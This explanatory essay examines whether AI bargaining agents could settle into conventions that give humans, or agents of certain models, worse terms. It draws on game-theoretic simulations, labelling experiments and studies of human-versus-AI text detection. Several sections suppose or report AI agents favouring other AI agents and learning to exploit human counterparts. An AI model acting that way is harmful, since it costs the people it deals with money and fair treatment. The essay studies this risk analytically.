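# Whether class conventions among AI agents pose a real risk to human interests

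## What a class convention among AI agents would be

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, negotiating or hiring, with some independence. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most also act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal, such as a shopper who wants a cheap flight or a firm with stock to sell. The party on the other side of a deal is the agent's counterpart, which may be a human, an agent that runs on a different model, or another copy of the same model.

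A class convention among AI agents would be a habit of offering a counterpart better or worse terms depending on whether it is a human or a machine, or which model it is, when nothing about the deal calls for the difference. Agents that make many deals may develop such a habit, and some researchers think it could cost people money. They draw on work in philosophy and economics on how human societies end up with customs that favour men over women, or one race over another.

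A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, such as driving on the left. Language models can learn such conventions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another copy on Indian rules. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated drives, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

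A class convention is a convention about who gets how much, in which a party's share depends on a tag. A tag is an observable label that has no bearing on the deal itself, such as "human" or the name of a model, and a class is everyone who carries the same tag. Conventions about shares can benefit one party at the other's expense, unlike the convention of driving on one side of the road, where people mostly care that everyone picks the same side.

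The philosopher Cailin O'Connor studies class conventions among humans. Her *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022) lists the division of housework among the cases that bargaining models can describe. A wife who expects her husband to do little and a husband who expects her to do a lot may each be acting sensibly, given what the other will do, and the arrangement can last for generations even though neither sex is better at housework. Such arrangements don't have to be planned. O'Connor quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1978 imagined a dominant group whose members trade with a minority only on terms very unfavourable to it, because each happens to have decided to do so, without any agreement among them.

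In a hypothetical flour market, a wholesaler would sell a pallet for anything above £90 and a bakery would pay up to £100, so there is £10 to divide. The wholesaler sells through an AI agent. Some bakeries also buy through agents, while in others the owner types the messages. Suppose that wholesalers' agents everywhere settle at £95 with another AI agent but insist on £97 from a human, and that human bakers pay £97 because they have learned that holding out gets them no flour. The flour and the bakers' willingness to pay are the same in both cases, and the only difference is the tag that marks the buyer as an AI agent or a human.

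### The demand game

The standard model of such a situation is the Nash demand game. Two parties each claim a share of a pie at the same time. If the claims fit within the pie, both get what they claimed. If not, each gets a lower payoff called the disagreement point, which represents what a party has when bargaining fails. O'Connor uses a pie of 10, allows only the claims 3, 5 and 7, and sets the disagreement point at 0. The table lists the buyer's payoff first and shows the equilibria in bold.

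| | Seller claims 3 | Seller claims 5 | Seller claims 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer claims 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | **3, 7** |
| Buyer claims 5 | 5, 3 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| Buyer claims 7 | **7, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A pure equilibrium is a pair of fixed claims where neither party could get more by changing only its own. There are three, and in each the claims add up to exactly 10. Two claims of 3 are not an equilibrium, because they leave 4 unclaimed and either party could take it by claiming 7 instead.

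The unequal equilibria are as stable as the equal one. Suppose the baker gets 3 and the wholesaler's agent gets 7. If the baker asks for 5, the claims total 12, the deal collapses and the baker gets nothing. If the agent asks for only 5, it gets 5 instead of 7. So neither has a reason to move toward the equal split on its own, although the baker would prefer that split.

This changes only if enough agents change their claims. Suppose a fraction *q* of wholesalers' agents would settle for 5 while the rest insist on 7. A baker who claims 5 then gets 5*q* on average, while one who claims 3 is certain to get 3, so the baker does better by claiming 5 only if *q* is above three fifths. If a fraction *r* of bakers hold out for 5, a wholesaler's agent gets 7(1 − *r*) on average by claiming 7 and a certain 5 by claiming 5, so it does better to give way once *r* passes two sevenths, or about 29%. Below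 that, a baker who holds out goes without flour and changes nothing. O'Connor similarly expects moral education or anti-bias training to achieve little in human societies unless many people start making different demands.

The outcome also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they don't reach a deal. A baker who could get a deal worth 4 elsewhere would never accept 3, so the equilibrium that gives bakers 3 would disappear. A class convention therefore hurts the baker most when every supplier's agent follows it and the baker has no alternative.

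The tag provides a way to assign the roles. In a single population of interchangeable parties who meet at random, "claim 7" cannot be everyone's rule, because somebody has to claim 3. With two visible groups, each party can follow a two-part rule, such as "claim 5 from my own kind and 3 from the others". Deals between the groups have the same three equilibria, but in the two unequal ones, one group now consistently takes 7 and the other takes 3. The payoffs don't determine which group takes 7, so the outcome depends on what the parties learn from past deals, which is partly accidental.

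Real bargainers may not behave like this. O'Connor notes that human subjects who play the demand game in laboratories almost always claim the equal share, even where they might gain by asking for more. Researchers have begun to test language models on the game too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version with 100 tokens to divide.

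### Three things it is easily confused with

If a human baker pays more than a machine would, the cause might be something other than a class convention. The economist Paula Onuchic has classified theories of unequal treatment, which helps distinguish the possible causes.

Dislike is one possible cause of unequal treatment. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic 2023) treats as the root of "taste-based" theories, employers find it unpleasant to hire Black workers who are just as productive as white ones. Arrow objected that employers without this taste should make more profit and in time take over the market. Competition does not undermine a convention in this way, because an agent that departs from it alone earns less. A convention also requires no attitude towards the other group. People do show in-group bias, a psychological tendency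 to treat members of their own group better, but *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor 2019) stresses that evolutionary models explain behaviour and are compatible with any mechanism that produces it. An AI agent could therefore give humans bad terms without anything resembling hostility.

Dislike and convention can reinforce each other, though. Onuchic describes a 1995 model by Dan Black in which job search takes time and some employers are prejudiced. Black workers then have poorer prospects if they keep looking, so they accept lower wages, and unprejudiced employers can offer them less too.

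A class convention differs from statistical discrimination, which uses a tag as evidence about quality. If human bakers cancelled orders more often than AI buyers did, a wholesaler's agent that could not see a buyer's record might charge humans extra to cover the risk. If it could see the record, the surcharge should disappear. Under a class convention, the agent would charge humans more even if it saw the record, simply because it expects them to pay.

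In practice, bias towards machine-written text can be hard to tell from a fair judgment of what the text describes. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had language models act as shopping assistants and choose between a product advertised in text written by a person and one advertised in text written by a language model. The models tended to choose the product with the machine-written advertisement. To test whether that text gave fair clues about the product, the researchers asked human judges to choose without knowing who had written each advertisement. They concluded that bias was the likelier explanation for products, but left the question open for scientific papers, where the style of an abstract may honestly reflect the style of the paper. Even the product result shows only a preference for a kind of text, not a convention, which would require each side to act on expectations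 about the other.

Lastly, the wholesaler may have told its agent to charge humans more. That is a pricing policy, and it ends when the wholesaler withdraws it. A class convention does not need such an order, because "Get the best price you can" would be enough if the agent learned from its deals that humans accept higher prices.

Onuchic's survey also covers theories that need neither prejudice nor inference. In a 2013 model by Marcin Pęski and Balázs Szentes, people who are identical apart from their group turn down profitable partnerships with outsiders because they expect their own group to shun them if they accept. As in the demand game, the pattern rests on expectations alone, though the threat here is being shunned rather than a failed deal.

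A recent experiment shows that a label alone can reduce what people earn, though a class convention would require more than a label. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analysed how 2,234 people bargained in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide, and any two members could close a deal. Every player was human, but some were labelled as AI to their opponents. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned an average of £0.725 a round and the others £0.879, a gap of about 18%. About 70% of the gap came from worse terms within deals, and the rest from being left out of deals.

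A label alone can therefore change the terms of a deal, and in this experiment the machines got the worse terms. But the gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds, and players could not see their own label, so the two sides could hardly share an expectation about which of them ought to take less. The experiment also leaves open whether people expected an AI to accept a smaller share or thought it deserved one.

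### The risk claim in five steps

O'Connor names three preconditions for lasting inequity between human groups: people recognise social categories, they condition their behaviour on them, and they learn to act to their own benefit. She thinks nearly every society meets all three. For AI agents each is an open question, and the claim that people would be worse off needs more besides. Taken apart, it says that:

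1. AI agents can tell which class a counterpart belongs to.
2. They let the class affect what they claim or offer.
3. Many agents, from different developers and with different principals, converge on the same unequal terms.
4. The resulting loss reaches people.
5. The pattern lasts, in spite of competition, retraining, regulation and whatever the losing side does to escape it.

All five steps must hold, so the claim is at most as probable as the least probable step. Strong evidence that agents recognise humans is not evidence that they converge. O'Connor's models have no equivalent of the fourth step, because the parties who end up with 3 in those models are already people. When an AI agent ends up with 3, nobody is harmed unless a person bears the shortfall.

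The loss could fall on different people. A direct human counterpart, someone who deals with an AI agent without an agent of their own, loses by getting a worse deal, as when the baker pays £97. A represented person, whose side of the deal an AI agent handles, loses if that agent carries the wrong tag, perhaps the name of a cheap or unpopular model. Godazgar and colleagues found nearly the same gap when they described the AI players as acting on behalf of a human (£0.148 a round) as when they described them as independent (£0.160), which suggests that an agent may face the penalty even when it represents a person. Hammond and colleagues discuss a related danger, "agentic inequality", in which people with weaker agents, or with none, may lose ground to people with stronger ones.

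It is harder to show that a class convention would harm people as a whole. A 7–3 split has the same total as a 5–5 split, so if the wholesaler's owner keeps the 7, the convention has only moved money from one person to another. That may be unjust, but it leaves humanity no poorer. For people as a whole to lose, the gains must stop reaching any human. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes one way this could happen. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation, and that the feedback keeping them aligned with those interests will weaken as AI displaces people.

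### Where researchers stand

Some researchers regard the risk as plausible. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, warn that agents may treat other AI agents as their own group and humans as outsiders. Laurito and colleagues foresee markets in which a moderate bias segregates human workers. In cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems could help solve problems of cooperation, Hammond and colleagues come closest to describing the risk. They suggest that AI systems may choose to deal more with each other than with humans, for reasons including speed, cost and bias, and that resources or power could become unequal as a result. They are concerned more with whom AI systems choose to deal with than with the terms of the deals.

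Others suspect that the result is an artifact of the game-theoretic models. A game with three possible claims and two fixed groups leaves out most of what happens in a market, and O'Connor acknowledges the traditional worry about using such simple models to understand a complex world. Experiments do not settle the question, since *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that language models side with a consensus of AI peers but do not discount a human majority the way they do other outsiders.

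A third camp sees a conflict between principals. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them. It defines a bargaining problem as one in which the principals prefer different outcomes, each of which would benefit both. On this view, a lopsided deal between the wholesaler's agent and the baker is a dispute between the wholesaler and the baker, not between humans and machines.

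## How arbitrary labels produce unequal shares in bargaining models

The payoffs of the demand game leave open which of its three equilibria a population will reach. Models of class conventions fill this gap with an account of how the parties learn. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a population that begins without customs and bargains over and over until habits form. Its members, or players, follow a simple rule and involve no AI. Each round has five steps:

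1. The computer draws pairs of players at random, so that each player bargains about once per period.
2. Each player looks up what its last *m* opponents claimed, and assumes that the next one will claim 3, 5 or 7 with the same frequencies.
3. It makes the claim that would earn the most on average against such an opponent. If two claims tie, it picks one at random.
4. With a small probability ε, it skips the calculation and claims 3, 5 or 7 at random. This stands for mistakes and experiments.
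5. Both players add the other's claim to their memory and drop the oldest one.

Players cannot talk to each other, do not know what others earn and have no sense of fairness.

### Working out the best claim

Suppose a share *pL* of the remembered opponents claimed 3, a share *pM* claimed 5 and the rest claimed 7. A claim of 3 always yields 3 because it is compatible with every opposing claim. A claim of 5 succeeds against opponents who claim 3 or 5, so it yields 5(*pL* + *pM*) on average. A claim of 7 succeeds only against opponents who claim 3, so it yields 7*pL* on average. The table shows these averages for three players who each remember ten meetings, with the best claim in bold.

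| Remembered opponents | Claiming 3 pays | Claiming 5 pays | Claiming 7 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claimed 3, three claimed 5, two claimed 7 | 3 | **4** | 3.5 |
| Seven claimed 3, one claimed 5, two claimed 7 | 3 | 4 | **4.9** |
| One claimed 3, three claimed 5, six claimed 7 | **3** | 2 | 0.7 |

A player who has mostly met modest opponents becomes greedy, and one who has mostly met greedy opponents gives in.

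Ten meetings can be a poor sample of the population. A player who happens to have met six hard bargainers will claim 3, even if most players would have accepted an even split.

### Why one population tends towards equal shares

When any two players can meet and players can't tell each other apart, those with similar experiences make the same claim, and only a claim of 5 sustains itself. If everyone claims 3, memories fill up with 3s and the best reply becomes 7, but once everyone claims 7, the best reply is 3 again. If everyone claims 5, the best reply is also 5. In one run by Axtell and colleagues, with 100 players, a memory of ten and ε at 0.2, nearly everyone expected an even split after 80 periods.

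A population can also get stuck before it reaches equal shares. In another run, some players claimed 7, others claimed 3 and hardly anyone claimed 5. Axtell and colleagues call this a fractious state. A player who has never met a claim of 5 has no reason to try one, because either 3 or 7 gets more than 5 against any mixture of 3s and 7s. Many pairs claimed too much or too little between them, so the average player got about 2.5 per meeting instead of 5. But there were no classes, since the same player might claim 7 at one time and 3 at another.

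### What two tags change

Axtell and colleagues then gave half the players a dark tag and half a light one. The two groups had equally long memories and followed the same rule. The only new feature was that players kept separate records for each tag, so a player who met a dark opponent consulted only its memories of dark opponents.

That is enough to make an unequal pattern sustain itself. Suppose that, by chance, light players' memories of dark opponents match the last row of the table, and dark players' memories of light opponents match the middle row. The light players then claim 3 and the dark players claim 7. Each new meeting between the groups replaces an old memory with one that fits the pattern, until light players remember dark players claiming only 7 and dark players remember light players claiming only 3. Each player makes the claim that is best given its own experience, which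 gives its opponent a reason to keep making the same claim.

The published runs had 50 players of each type, a memory of 20 and ε at 0.2, and differed in their random starting memories. In one, the population was close to equal shares both within and between types after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, dark players and light players each divided the pie equally among themselves, but in mixed pairs the dark player took 7 and the light player 3. Another run reached the state Axtell and colleagues found most interesting, in which the dark players were united and took 7 from the light players, who were also stuck in a fractious state among themselves.

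### How often unequal shares appear

These runs are illustrations, and Axtell and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurs. O'Connor summarises the outcomes as mostly fair, with unfair ones appearing consistently.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment found unequal shares much rarer. In *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011) used the original settings of 100 players and a memory of 20, and never saw one group dominate the other. They contacted Axtell to check that they had the right decision rule. Unequal shares appeared only after they cut the population to 20 and the memory to five, and even then they were very unlikely. *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, a related paper by Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares, also reports no such outcome under the original rule.

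The best-reply calculation suggests why. If a player's starting memories are random, they contain about equal numbers of 3s, 5s and 7s, so claiming 5 yields 3.33 on average, compared with 3 for claiming 3 and 2.33 for claiming 7. With a memory of 20, the mix is rarely far from equal, so most players begin by claiming 5. With a memory of five, the mix can easily be uneven enough to change the best claim. In Poza and colleagues' example, a player who remembers three 3s, one 5 and one 7 does best by claiming 7. Chance therefore has more influence when memories are short and groups are small.

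The starting point may matter too. Axtell and colleagues started at least one of their single-population runs near the mixture at which all three claims have the same expected payoff. Only about 17% of the claims in that mixture are claims of 5, which makes it easier for the population to drift away from equal shares.

Poza and colleagues made a small change to the decision rule by having players reply only to the claim they remembered most often, which the researchers considered more realistic than computing averages. The player in the first row of the table, who remembers five 3s, three 5s and two 7s, would then claim 7 instead of 5. Under this rule one group came to dominate the other much more often, although the paper gives no percentages. If all mixtures of remembered claims are equally likely, players would claim 5 in response to about 46% of them under the original rule and a third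 under the new one.

*Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* (Poza, Santos and colleagues, 2011), by the same group, placed 100 players on a grid where they met only their neighbours and used the simpler rule. Of 10,000 runs, 81% ended in one of the patterns from the original model, including the equal ones. In many of the others, different clusters of players settled into different patterns. When dark and light players occupied separate zones with two borders between them, as in one set-up in *New Insights*, the dark players could take 7 at one border and 3 at the other. A market of loosely connected parts could therefore have several local conventions and no single losing class.

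In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2018) changed how players learn. Each player keeps a score for each of its three possible claims instead of remembering what others claimed. After every deal, all three scores shrink by 5%, and the score of the claim just made rises by what it earned. The probability of making a claim is proportional to exp(β*J*), where *J* is the claim's score and β measures how strongly past earnings influence the choice.

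With this rule, unequal shares between tagged groups arose when one group already leaned towards high claims at the start, and this bias then grew and became permanent. They never arose from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but does not create it.

His formula shows why the pattern lasts. With a pie of size 1, a player who always claims and gets 0.3 ends up with a score of 0.3/0.05 = 6 for that claim and about 0 for the others. With β = 2, as in his simulations, the player makes a different claim about once in 80,000 deals. If its opponent claims 0.7 as usual, the different claim earns nothing, so the player gains no reason to repeat it.

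Tags can thus support unequal shares under all these learning rules, but from a neutral start they do so anywhere from never to fairly often, depending on details unrelated to the tags. Given Weisbuch's result, it is important whether AI agents are already biased when they enter the market.

### How long unequal shares last

In the original model, no state is permanent, because random claims can eventually upset any habit. Axtell and colleagues report a mathematical result that, over the very long run, the population spends most of its time at or near equal shares, both within and between groups, if ε is small, memories are long and the population is large relative to the memory length.

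An unequal convention takes fewer accidents to upset than an equal one. A dark player who remembers ten light opponents claiming 3 will claim 7. If accidents replace three of those memories with 5s, claiming 7 yields 4.9 on average and claiming 5 yields 5, so the player switches to 5. For a player who remembers ten claims of 5, claiming 5 still yields as much as claiming 3 even if four of those memories become 7s.

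The wait can still be very long. With ε at 0.1, a light player who would normally claim 3 claims 5 by accident once in 30 meetings. At any given moment, a dark player with a memory of ten has about a 1 in 270 chance of remembering enough of these accidents to lower its claim to 5. With a memory of 20 it needs to remember six, and the chance falls below 1 in 20,000. One dark player lowering its claim has little effect, because light players, like the bakers in the flour market, keep claiming 3 until more than 60% of the opponents they remember have settled for 5.

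Axtell and colleagues measured how long a single population takes to move from a fractious state to equal shares. With ten players and ε at 0.1, the transition took more than 100,000 periods on average when memory length was 13, and about a million when it was 18. The time grows exponentially with both memory length and population size, and one fractious state lasted more than a billion periods. More frequent random claims shorten the transition. Poza and colleagues replicated the effects of memory and noise.

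No such measurements exist for class conventions. Axtell and colleagues tried a case that should have favoured change, with ten players of each type, a memory of ten and ε at 0.1. Escapes from the state with one dominant group and one divided group were so rare that they did not study them systematically, whereas a single fractious population had escaped in about a thousand periods. Class conventions therefore seem to last longer than fractious states, but nobody in this line of work has established how much longer, or whether the time grows in the same way.

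Axtell and colleagues concede that people in human societies could not have a million interactions each. AI agents can bargain much faster, so an unequal convention among them might break down within a realistic time. But deals between AI agents and humans can happen only as fast as the humans take part, and chance would be far less likely to shift an AI agent that keeps records of thousands of deals than a player that remembers only 20. Axtell and colleagues also note that change can come much sooner when players deal mainly with neighbours, because a local switch requires only a few of them.

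### Which group loses

In all these simulations the groups start out interchangeable. If the dark players are AI agents and the light ones humans, AI agents are as likely as humans to end up with 7. The model gives reason to think that one class could lose, but no reason to think that it would be humans. In the labelling experiment by Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, the players labelled as AI earned less. The claim that humans would lose therefore depends on some difference between the two groups that makes that outcome more likely.

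One such difference is bargaining power, which these models usually represent by the disagreement point. In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) modelled academics who divide the work and credit for joint projects. A failed project may do little harm to an established professor but end a graduate student's career. O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* that she and Bruner gave one group more power in three ways. A higher disagreement point or more income from elsewhere made that group more likely to get the larger share. A better alternative to bargaining, such as a solo project, made it less likely to get the smaller one.

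O'Connor attributes the effect of disagreement points to the speed of learning. Someone who loses little when a deal fails has little reason to switch to low claims, so the other side tends to back down sooner. The effect depends on the learning rule. In the model of Axtell and colleagues, outside income would add the same amount to the payoff of every claim, so the best claim would stay the same.

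A higher disagreement point does change the best claim, even there. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2022) gives an example with claims of 4, 5 and 6, in which a player remembers one opponent who claimed 5 and three who claimed 6. If failing to agree yields nothing, claiming 4 earns 4 on average, claiming 5 earns 1.25 and claiming 6 earns nothing, so the player claims 4. If failing to agree yields 4, claiming 5 earns 4.25 on average and the other two claims earn 4, so the player claims 5, which is half the total.

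In one model, a few powerful members can tilt the terms for everyone who shares their tag. One player in a population of ten had a higher disagreement point (the payoff a player gets if bargaining fails) than the rest. The higher it was, the more often that player's whole group ended up claiming 6, and the less often it ended up claiming 4. The other group learned to be careful with the powerful player and treated everyone with the same tag the same way. When the two groups had equal power, each was equally likely to end up with the smaller share.

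This worked even when players kept a separate record for each familiar partner and used the group's record only to fill gaps. It disappeared when each player had a single permanent partner from the start, because then nobody could apply what they learned from one opponent to another. In one variant, players mixed for 100 rounds before they settled into permanent pairs. With the strongest disagreement points, about 90% of the powerful players and 31% of the ordinary members of their group ended up claiming 6. LaCroix and O'Connor say that 31% is twice what they would expect without a difference in power. That implies that with equal groups, roughly 15% of players on each side would claim 6, so about three in ten pairs would divide the pie unequally.

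A group can benefit without having more powerful members than the other. In another version, both groups had four powerful members, but one group's powerful members bargained twice as often as everyone else. That group gained the advantage because more opponents learned from its powerful members.

Suppose a few large flour wholesalers can easily afford to lose a sale, so their AI agents bargain hard. Bakers who learn to give in to those agents might also give in to the agent of a small wholesaler that badly needs the sale. But the same mechanism could protect humans. If a few human buyers were powerful enough to walk away, AI agents might learn to offer better terms to humans in general.

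Group size can also matter, as O'Connor explains in describing what the philosopher Justin Bruner calls the cultural red king effect. If a market contains 90 AI agents and ten humans who all meet at random, a human deals with an AI agent about nine times out of ten, while an AI agent rarely meets a human, so the humans learn sooner how to deal with the other group. They often first learn to make the safe low claim, and the AI agents then learn to take advantage of it. Under other payoffs, high claims do better early on, and the small group gains the advantage. O'Connor expects the effect to hurt poor minorities most, because people with little to fall back on avoid risky claims. She cites an experiment by Mohseni and colleagues (2021) in which smaller groups of human subjects also tended to do worse.

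In some of these models, a group benefits from having a longer memory. O'Connor reports that the economist Peyton Young, who helped create the original model, found that such a group gains because it switches claims less often. Edoardo Gallo found a similar advantage for the better-connected group, whose members hear about more deals.

It is unclear how these effects would combine for AI agents. An agent with a complete record of its firm's sales would have an advantage over a baker who remembers only the last few deliveries. But if the agent also adjusted its claims quickly after each deal, it could learn to give in before the baker did. Humans would be the minority only in markets where most buyers and sellers already used agents.

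An early advantage can also compound. In models from O'Connor's 2019 book, a group that gains more now has a higher disagreement point later, meaning it gets more if bargaining fails. One group always ended up permanently ahead, and a small initial difference in power was highly likely to determine which group that was.

### Whether the models explain anything real

A common criticism is that such models show only how inequality could arise, not that it did arise that way. LaCroix and O'Connor largely accept this. They call their models highly idealised, think it unlikely that real populations form bargaining conventions by exactly these processes, and propose to use the results in a "how-possibly" way. Used this way, a simulation can show that unequal customs need not come from prejudice or differences in ability, but not what caused a particular custom or how likely a new one is.

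The models also leave out force, such as threats, robbery and enslavement. O'Connor contrasts this with the philosopher Charles Mills's account, in which the racial order arose through colonial conquest and was an agreement among white people that excluded everyone else. Weisbuch similarly points out that wars and invasions have often led to discrimination that long outlasted them. This fits his simulations, in which learning preserves a bias that something else caused.

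O'Connor replies that the result is robust and needs only her three preconditions: recognisable categories, behaviour that depends on them and self-interested learning. Unequal outcomes appear whether individuals learn from their own experience or copy successful members of their group. They also appear in other games, such as one where two parties must take different jobs and one job is better. She sees the absence of force as a strength, because it shows that equally powerful groups can still end up with unequal shares. Adding differences in power to the models makes unequal outcomes more likely.

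The reply is stronger on whether unequal conventions can persist than on how often they arise. In all the versions above, unequal conventions sustain themselves once they exist. LaCroix and O'Connor go further and write that equity is "no longer the expected outcome" once a population is divided into social groups. But one of the works they cite for this is the replication in which Poza and colleagues found that unequal outcomes were very rare under the original rule. The minimal conditions make a class convention possible, but its probability depends on the learning rule, the starting point and the balance of power. Modelers also usually assume that tags are easy to read and impossible to change.

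In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018), published before AI agents based on language models existed, Roger Whitaker, Gualtiero Colombo and David Rand nevertheless suggested that results of this kind extend to machines. They simulated simple agents that could help members of their own group or outsiders, and that copied the strategies of more successful agents. Prejudice against outsiders evolved, and the researchers concluded that such prejudice does not require sophisticated human thinking and could have implications for autonomous systems. Because their agents decided whether to help and did not bargain over shares, the simulation is better evidence that machines could exclude outsiders than that they would offer outsiders worse terms.

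## Whether AI agents and humans can be sorted reliably into classes

In the bargaining models, every player has a tag that it cannot change and that all the others can read. Race and sex come fairly close to this in human societies, but "human" and "AI agent" may not, because the parties to an online deal mostly see each other's text, and anyone can have a machine write theirs. If bakers in the flour market pay £97 as humans and £95 through an AI agent, every baker has a reason to use an agent, and the class that pays £97 could lose all its members.

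### What happens when players can change their tag

Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues simulated this kind of escape in *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*. Their model has a strong group and a weak group, with 50 players in each. Two players bargain over a pie of 10 by each claiming 4, 5 or 6. If a deal fails, weak players get nothing and strong players get up to 4, depending on the run. All strong players start with tag A and all weak players with tag B. Each player has a claim for partners with tag A and a claim for partners with tag B. In every round, everyone bargains with everyone else. Players then pair up within their own group, and the one who earned less may copy the other's claims and tag. Each player also has a 2% chance per round of copying the tag of someone from either group.

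In a simulation run heading for an unequal convention, strong players start with tag A and weak players with tag B. Strong players claim 6 from tag B and 5 from tag A, while weak players accept 4 from tag A. A weak player who switches to tag A and claims 5 from others with that tag gets 5 from strong players, who mistake it for one of their own. It now earns more than other weak players, so they copy it. As more of them switch, the tags no longer indicate who will accept 4, and the population behaves like a single group, in which equal shares are the usual outcome. In the simulations, equal shares were much more common when tags could change, especially when one group had much more power.

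The outcome depends on whether weak players can switch tags. Equal shares were likely when only weak players could switch, but unequal shares remained common when only strong players could, because strong players gain from being recognisable and kept their tags distinct.

Unfair outcomes can persist even when players can change tags. O'Connor sums up this work by saying that unfair equilibria are not possible when people can change categories, but in some simulation runs everyone ended up with the same tag, and strong players still claimed 6 from everyone while weak players claimed 4. This pattern sustains itself if the strong group loses little when deals fail. The weak group gets less, though this isn't a class convention because the tag no longer affects anything. Similarly, a baker disguised as a machine would escape bad terms for humans, but not bad terms for bakers with only one supplier.

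### What happens when tags are hard to read

Popa-Wyatt and colleagues also tested tags that players could not change but sometimes misread. Strong players now got 3 when a deal failed. With perfectly readable tags, the strong group ended up taking 6 in 72% of runs. That figure fell to 10% when others mistook strong players for weak ones a quarter of the time, but only to 56% when they mistook weak players for strong ones equally often.

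The two mistakes reduce a strong player's payoff by different amounts. If a strong player takes a weak player for a strong one, it claims 5 instead of 6 and loses 1. If a weak player takes a strong player for a weak one, it claims 5, as it would from another weak player, and the deal fails because the strong player claims 6. Other strong players also sometimes take a strong player for a weak one and claim 6 from it. If one identification in four is wrong, a strong player who claims 6 from everyone who looks weak averages 4.8 in those deals. It would average 4.9 by claiming 5, so the unequal convention no longer benefits it.

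If AI agents were the favoured class, a convention against humans would be most fragile where others often mistook AI agents for humans. The disadvantaged side could also create this confusion by treating both classes alike, although it would lose deals at first.

### Why groups settle on reliable markers

In *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism*, Bright, Gabriel and colleagues examined such models from the perspective of the group that gains. In one model, players usually copied members of their own group, but 1% of the time they copied someone from the other group, taking on both that player's tag and claims. This was enough to end unequal treatment between tags, so a powerful group does better if others cannot copy its tag.

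They also gave the powerful group a choice between two markers of weakness. One identified weak players every time, and the other failed with some probability. As the second marker failed more often, fewer powerful players used it, but unequal treatment stayed as common as before because those players switched to the reliable marker. An unreliable marker therefore protects the weaker group only if no better marker is available.

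Bright and colleagues argue that this helps explain why capitalist societies organised inequality around race, which is easy to see, inherited and hard to change. Authorities sometimes worked to keep racial differences visible. Sumptuary laws in European colonies, for example, barred racially dominated groups from wearing jewellery and clothes associated with more advantaged ones. The simulations show that powerful groups can learn to rely on such markers, but they don't establish that race came to matter in this way.

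A class convention could therefore arise among AI agents even if writing style is an unreliable sign of whether a counterpart is a human or an AI. An agent could also judge by how fast the counterpart replies, whether its orders arrive through a web page or a software interface, or what identity documents it presents.

### Telling humans from machines

AI models have quickly become good at recognising machine-written text, at least when the text is long. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models single documents averaging about 750 words and asked who had written them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon spotted 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, models also had to judge who had come up with the ideas. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got both the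 writer and the source of the ideas right 27% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 91% of the time. A check with one of OpenAI's current models costs less than three cents per document, so a wholesaler could afford it on any sizeable order.

Bargaining messages are usually shorter, however, and a party may hide what it is. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 557 pairs of chats from a Turing test, in which a person questions a human and a machine and guesses which is which. Models read both chats in each pair and tried to pick the human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the people who had asked the questions and 50% for random guessing.

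The machine was much harder to identify when it was told to play a character. Opus picked the human in 96% of pairs when the machine played itself, but in only 59% when the machine was told to play an introverted, nerdy college student. People's accuracy fell from 69% to 40%, so they took the machine for the human more often than not. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in wording, was right 89% of the time overall and did equally well when the machine played the student. But it too had two chats to compare. When it had to classify one chat at a time, as a wholesaler's agent would, it was right 77% of the time.

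These figures may now be too high or too low, because the machines in the chats were models from 2025 or earlier and the judges were weaker than those Desai and colleagues tested. The questioners were also trying to expose the machine, which a baker ordering flour would not do. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a study of group chats that mixed people and AI agents, also found that the agents too often judged other agents to be human, and that people did better.

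If AI agents are the favoured class, the mistake that did most damage to the convention in the simulations by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues is taking machines for humans. But under such a convention an AI agent would gain nothing by posing as a person, and it could announce that it is a machine. Posing as a person benefits an AI agent only where humans get the better terms, as they did in the labelling experiment by Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri. Whether a person can pass for a machine matters more to the risk claim.

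The most obvious way for people to hide that they are human is to have an AI agent handle the deal, though its success may depend on how much they leave to the agent. Desai and colleagues included texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the words. Fable 5.2 detected AI involvement in the wording of 81% of these texts and attributed the ideas to a human in 99%. Some of the texts had received only light edits, which makes the human easier to detect. Still, a baker who writes an offer and asks a chatbot to tidy it up might remain recognisable as human, and would reveal much less by letting an agent decide what to offer.

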